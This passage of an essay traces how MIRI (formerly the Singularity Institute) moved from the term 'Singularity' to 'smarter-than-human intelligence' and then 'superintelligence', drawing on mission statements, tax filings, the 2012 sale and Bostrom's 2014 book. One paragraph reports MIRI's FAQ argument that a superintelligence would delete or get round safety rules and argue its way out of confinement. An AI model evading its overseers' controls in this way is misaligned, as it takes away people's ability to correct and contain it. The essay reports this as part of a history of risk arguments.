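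Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, pointed out that Stanford was organising the event and the institute was only co-sponsoring it. But the institute convened the 2007 conference itself, and the overview page again used Kurzweil's words, as a blogger recorded in *Singularity Summit in San Francisco 8,9 September 2007* (2007). Emerson already found the word "singularity" a hindrance. When the critic at Fight Aging! accused the institute of being obsessed with bringing about a dreadful event, Emerson suggested replacing the word with "Friendly AI", the institute's name for AI that is reliably good for humanity.

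Others did adopt the institute's definition. Curlie, a web directory, still had it word for word at the top of its Singularity page in February 2021. More often, people who adopted it combined it with the meaning Yudkowsky had opposed. Bailey wrote in 2007 that "exponentially accelerating information technology" would produce the smarter-than-human AI. ExplainingTheFuture's *The Singularity* quotes the institute's definition but prefers a wider one based on "exponential and disruptive technologies".

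The idea of the Singularity as accelerating change spread further. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) reported on the institute's own conference, attended by more than 800 people, and explained the Singularity as the time when technology progresses so rapidly that machine intelligence merges with and surpasses human intelligence. An encyclopedia article copied by EncycloSearch begins with uncontrollable technological growth before turning to Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky himself was also confused with this school of thought. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* admitted that in 2008 he had taken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil.

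Kurzweil's bestseller was one reason. *Better word than "singularity"*, a post on the blog Brad Ideas, says the book gave the term "a big boost", though the blogger had advised Kurzweil against it. The post also objects that the word makes no sense to people with mathematical training, because Vinge's event is not a curve going to infinity. The institute's definition of "singularity" conflicted with the word's ordinary technical meaning.

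The institute's allies eventually stopped defending a single meaning of "Singularity". According to Futurismic's *The three schools of Singularitarianism*, the transhumanist writer Michael Anissimov argued that competing interpretations had left the word without a useful meaning. He said the milestone that mattered was creating superintelligence, whether technology in general was speeding up or slowing down. The *FAI FAQ draft*, written in 2011 or later for an introduction to Friendly AI, presented all three of Yudkowsky's schools. On his own website, Yudkowsky wrote that "Singularity" had once had a much narrower meaning and had since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He told readers to forget the word, then explained that technology would soon break the upper bound on intelligence.

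## When did "superintelligence" take over, and how completely?

The phrase "smarter-than-human intelligence" did not appear in the institute's official mission until the 2010s, long after Yudkowsky began using it to define the Singularity. The institute was already using "superintelligence" in some of its texts when Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and it was still using both terms in 2026.

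### The mission statements

American charities describe their purpose each year on a public tax return, Form 990, and Timelines gives the institute's early wording. From 2000 to 2006, the purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007, it became developing "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" (AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can) and supporting a community of researchers. The version for 2010 to 2012 put more weight on theory and added improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology. None of the three mentions smarter-than-human intelligence, although the institute's website had used the phrase since at least 2004.

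The phrase appears in the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011, which gives the mission as "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society." The earlier statements had described an AI that the institute would build or help to build, while this one covered smarter-than-human intelligence created by anyone. It also seems to have been mainly about machines, because the plan calls smarter-than-human intelligence "an engineering project that may impact billions of lives". The institute still used the word "Singularity", and its priorities for the following year included research on "creating a positive singularity".

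The tax returns changed two years later. According to Timelines, the 2013 return gave the purpose as ensuring that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". It then listed research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", implementing a smarter-than-human intelligence with "humane, stable goals". The institute, whose whole purpose in 2000 had been to build an AI, would now do so only if necessary.

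The wording has hardly changed since. Civic Intelligence, a website with extracts from charities' filings, has the same text for 2014, and so does MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), which covers 2024. All these versions offer advice to "researchers, leasers [evidently meaning "leaders"] and laypeople". MIRI has apparently copied the paragraph from one return to the next for more than a decade, so its survival is weak evidence that anyone there still prefers the phrase. MIRI had to write the 2024 return's account of that year's work afresh, and there it refers to "risks from artificial superintelligence".

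### Giving up "Singularity"

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012), which teaches business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies, announced that it had acquired the Singularity Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and web domain. Kurzweil was a co-founder and the chancellor of the university, so the name went to the school of thought whose use of "singularity" Yudkowsky had opposed. The university planned to widen the conference to its own subjects, including energy, medicine and design.

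Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, said in the announcement that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. He said the money would help pay for technical research, and that he wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) told supporters that the organisation had spent most of its 12 years building a movement and was now making "a major transition". Joshua Fox, who wrote about the sale on the discussion site LessWrong, thought the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute.

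The institute had also agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013. Researchers surveyed for its market research had said that they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and had warned that an organisation's activities can change. MIRI therefore chose a general name, as university departments tend to do. It said that its mission "remains the same" and quoted the sentence from the 2011 plan, keeping the phrase "smarter-than-human intelligence" after dropping "Singularity", the word that the phrase was meant to define.

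Some supporters were glad to see "Singularity" go. *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, says that the word had "pretty much lost its meaning" and gave newcomers "weird initial associations". Yudkowsky's advice to "forget the word" may be older than the sale. The web page where he gave it lists a book as due out in late 2006, though the page also uses MIRI's name, so someone must have edited it in 2013 or later. One of his reasons was that the kind of Singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law".

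### "Machine superintelligence" before Bostrom's book

MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, marked as current to 2013, has separate entries for "greater-than-human intelligence" and "superintelligence". A machine has greater-than-human intelligence only if it is better than people at reaching its goals and can reach them in more kinds of situation. Unlike the institute's old definition, this one clearly excludes machines that are ahead in only one field, such as Deep Blue or an AI that can only prove theorems.

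MIRI also wrote in the FAQ that a brain emulation running a million times faster than a person would not immediately be smarter than human, only "faster-than-human".

MIRI used Bostrom's 1998 definition of "superintelligence" and conceded that the words "much" and "practically" in it were vague. It described the intelligence explosion as a process that would lead to "machine superintelligence", and some people thought such an explosion was the most likely way to reach it.

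Most of the FAQ's discussion of danger is about superintelligence, and the arguments depend on the machine being far more intelligent than its makers. MIRI said that rules to stop a machine from doing harm "pit human design skills against superintelligence", and that the machine would delete them or find a way round them. It made a similar case against keeping the machine off the internet, saying that a superintelligence would think of far more persuasive arguments for its release than people can imagine.

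Neither argument works as well for a mind only slightly smarter than the cleverest person. Such a mind might be outnumbered by capable engineers who had years to prepare. MIRI did not give this as its reason for choosing the word, but an organisation that mostly argues about danger has good reason to use "superintelligence", the term with the higher threshold.

The same emphasis appears in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon in the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. The chapter reviews the evidence for and against three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that "vastly superhuman AI" would then probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. MIRI's April 2013 announcement, *"Singularity Hypotheses" Published*, describes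 the collection's subject as "the prospect of machine superintelligence", although the collection's title uses the older word "singularity".

These claims go from human-level intelligence to intelligence far above it. They include no separate step for the moment a machine first becomes slightly smarter than any human, which the institute had once called the Singularity.

### Two books in 2014

In February 2014, MIRI published *Smarter Than Us*, a short book it had commissioned from the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong. MIRI's *New eBook* (2014) summarises the book's argument that humans control the future because they are the smartest species, not because they are the strongest or fastest, so once machines are smarter "we'll be handing them the steering wheel". As in the institute's old definition, the argument doesn't specify how much smarter than humans the machines must be. *"Smarter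 than us" is out!*, another announcement of the book, uses "smarter-than-human AI". But the Apple bookstore's description of Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014) gives MIRI's subject as "artificial superintelligence", though the publisher may have written the description later.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in July. Timelines describes him as a research adviser to MIRI who never worked there, and says MIRI "contributed substantially" to the book's publication. Its source is a comment on an internet forum, so it is hard to know how large the contribution was.

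Yudkowsky's influence on the argument is clearer. Bostrom repeated Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. MIRI also promoted the book, running an online reading group when it appeared in the United States and hosting Bostrom for a talk at the University of California, Berkeley, in September 2014 (MIRI 2014).

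The book reached many people who had probably never read anything by the institute. In 2015, Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, called it "by far the best work on these issues to date" and noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it. Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI safe, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. Several newspaper and magazine writers tried to refute the book by pointing to the limits of AI at the time. Brundage replied that they had missed the point, since Bostrom thought the safety problem was hard enough to need work even if superintelligent systems were decades away. Muehlhauser reported that "The Myth of AI", a discussion on the website Edge, was partly a response to the book and to comments by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

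The more serious objections were about whether an AI would rise far above the human level quickly, or at all. Bostrom had described the speed of the rise with a simple relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

"Optimisation power" here means the effort that goes into improving the system, not Yudkowsky's measure in bits. "Recalcitrance" is how hard the system is to improve. The developers supply most of the effort at first, but Bostrom expected a "crossover point" after which the AI supplies most of it. Since a more intelligent AI can contribute more, improvement could then become very fast.

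The researcher Katja Grace questioned how much extra effort speeds up a technology's improvement. Using spending as a rough measure of effort, she found surprisingly little evidence of a strong effect. Hanson objected that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which use many separate skills. He argued that there was no single place to improve it, so he could not see how one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

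The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought progress might eventually stall because problems become exponentially more complex. Computers might then be as smart as humans, but with much quicker access to knowledge. He called this "very different from the super-intelligence notion".

Bengio's example shows how the two terms differ. A machine that reasons as well as the best scientist and can instantly look up everything ever published would arguably be smarter than any human, but it might not be a superintelligence. Someone who believed in Bengio's wall could still expect smarter-than-human AI, and would have good reason to avoid Bostrom's term "superintelligence".

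### Usage since 2014

MIRI at first kept using "smarter-than-human" after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. In July 2015, it praised the book for drawing attention to "long-term risks posed by smarter-than-human artificially intelligent systems". Its research plan, quoted in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, cites Bostrom's chapter on teaching values to machines but describes the goal as "aligned smarter-than-human systems", meaning systems whose aims agree with human interests.

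The phrase became narrower. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* gives the mission as ensuring that "smarter-than-human artificially intelligent systems have a positive impact". The tax return instead uses "intelligence", which could include an enhanced person. At some stage MIRI also had a mission that mentioned neither "smarter-than-human" nor "superintelligence". EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes it as developing "formal tools for the clean design and analysis of general-purpose AI systems".

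By July 2026, MIRI's "About" page began with the danger of human extinction from "artificial superintelligence (ASI)". A few lines later, MIRI warned that companies would succeed in building "smarter-than-human AI" before anyone knew how to make it safe. MIRI now seems to treat the two terms as synonyms. In its account of 2000 to 2003, Yudkowsky realises that aligning "smarter-than-human AI" with human values is a problem, and the institute responds by working on "ASI alignment". In 1998, Yudkowsky had wanted to reserve "superintelligence" for something far greater than human.

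Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The American edition is subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and the British edition *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*. The central warning in both is about artificial superintelligence.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, including Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. They meant AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which is very close to Bostrom's definition.

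Companies use the word for what they hope to build. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people pursue their own goals. That sounds more like a very good assistant than anything Yudkowsky would have called a superintelligence in 1998.

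### Why the change happened

Outside MIRI, Bostrom's book is probably the main reason "superintelligence" became the usual word. It was a serious book that famous people recommended, and its title was a single word that was easy to repeat. MIRI's nearest equivalent, Armstrong's book, was only 51 pages long. Without figures for how often people used each term before and after 2014, though, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the book and how much from the companies that later adopted the word.

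The book accounts for less of the change in MIRI's own usage. MIRI was writing about "machine superintelligence" more than a year before the book came out, and was still using its own phrase a year afterwards. Bostrom did influence the institute's vocabulary, but the FAQ shows that the influence came from his 1998 paper.

MIRI's growing focus on AI does not explain why it would prefer one term to the other. Both could originally refer to enhanced people as well as machines, and writers narrowed both to machines by changing the wording slightly. "Smarter-than-human intelligence" became "smarter-than-human AI", and "superintelligence" became "machine superintelligence" or "artificial superintelligence".

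The loss of "Singularity" probably mattered more. Until 2012, the institute had that short name for the event it cared about, and could use "smarter-than-human intelligence" to explain it. After the sale it needed another short name, and the longer phrase is too clumsy for a headline. But MIRI still had no short name in 2015, and managed with the longer phrase.

The delay may be due to MIRI's audience. For several years after the renaming, MIRI worked mainly on mathematical research. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, it shifted to warning the public and politicians, many of whom had probably already seen the word "superintelligence" in Bostrom's book or the publicity that followed it.
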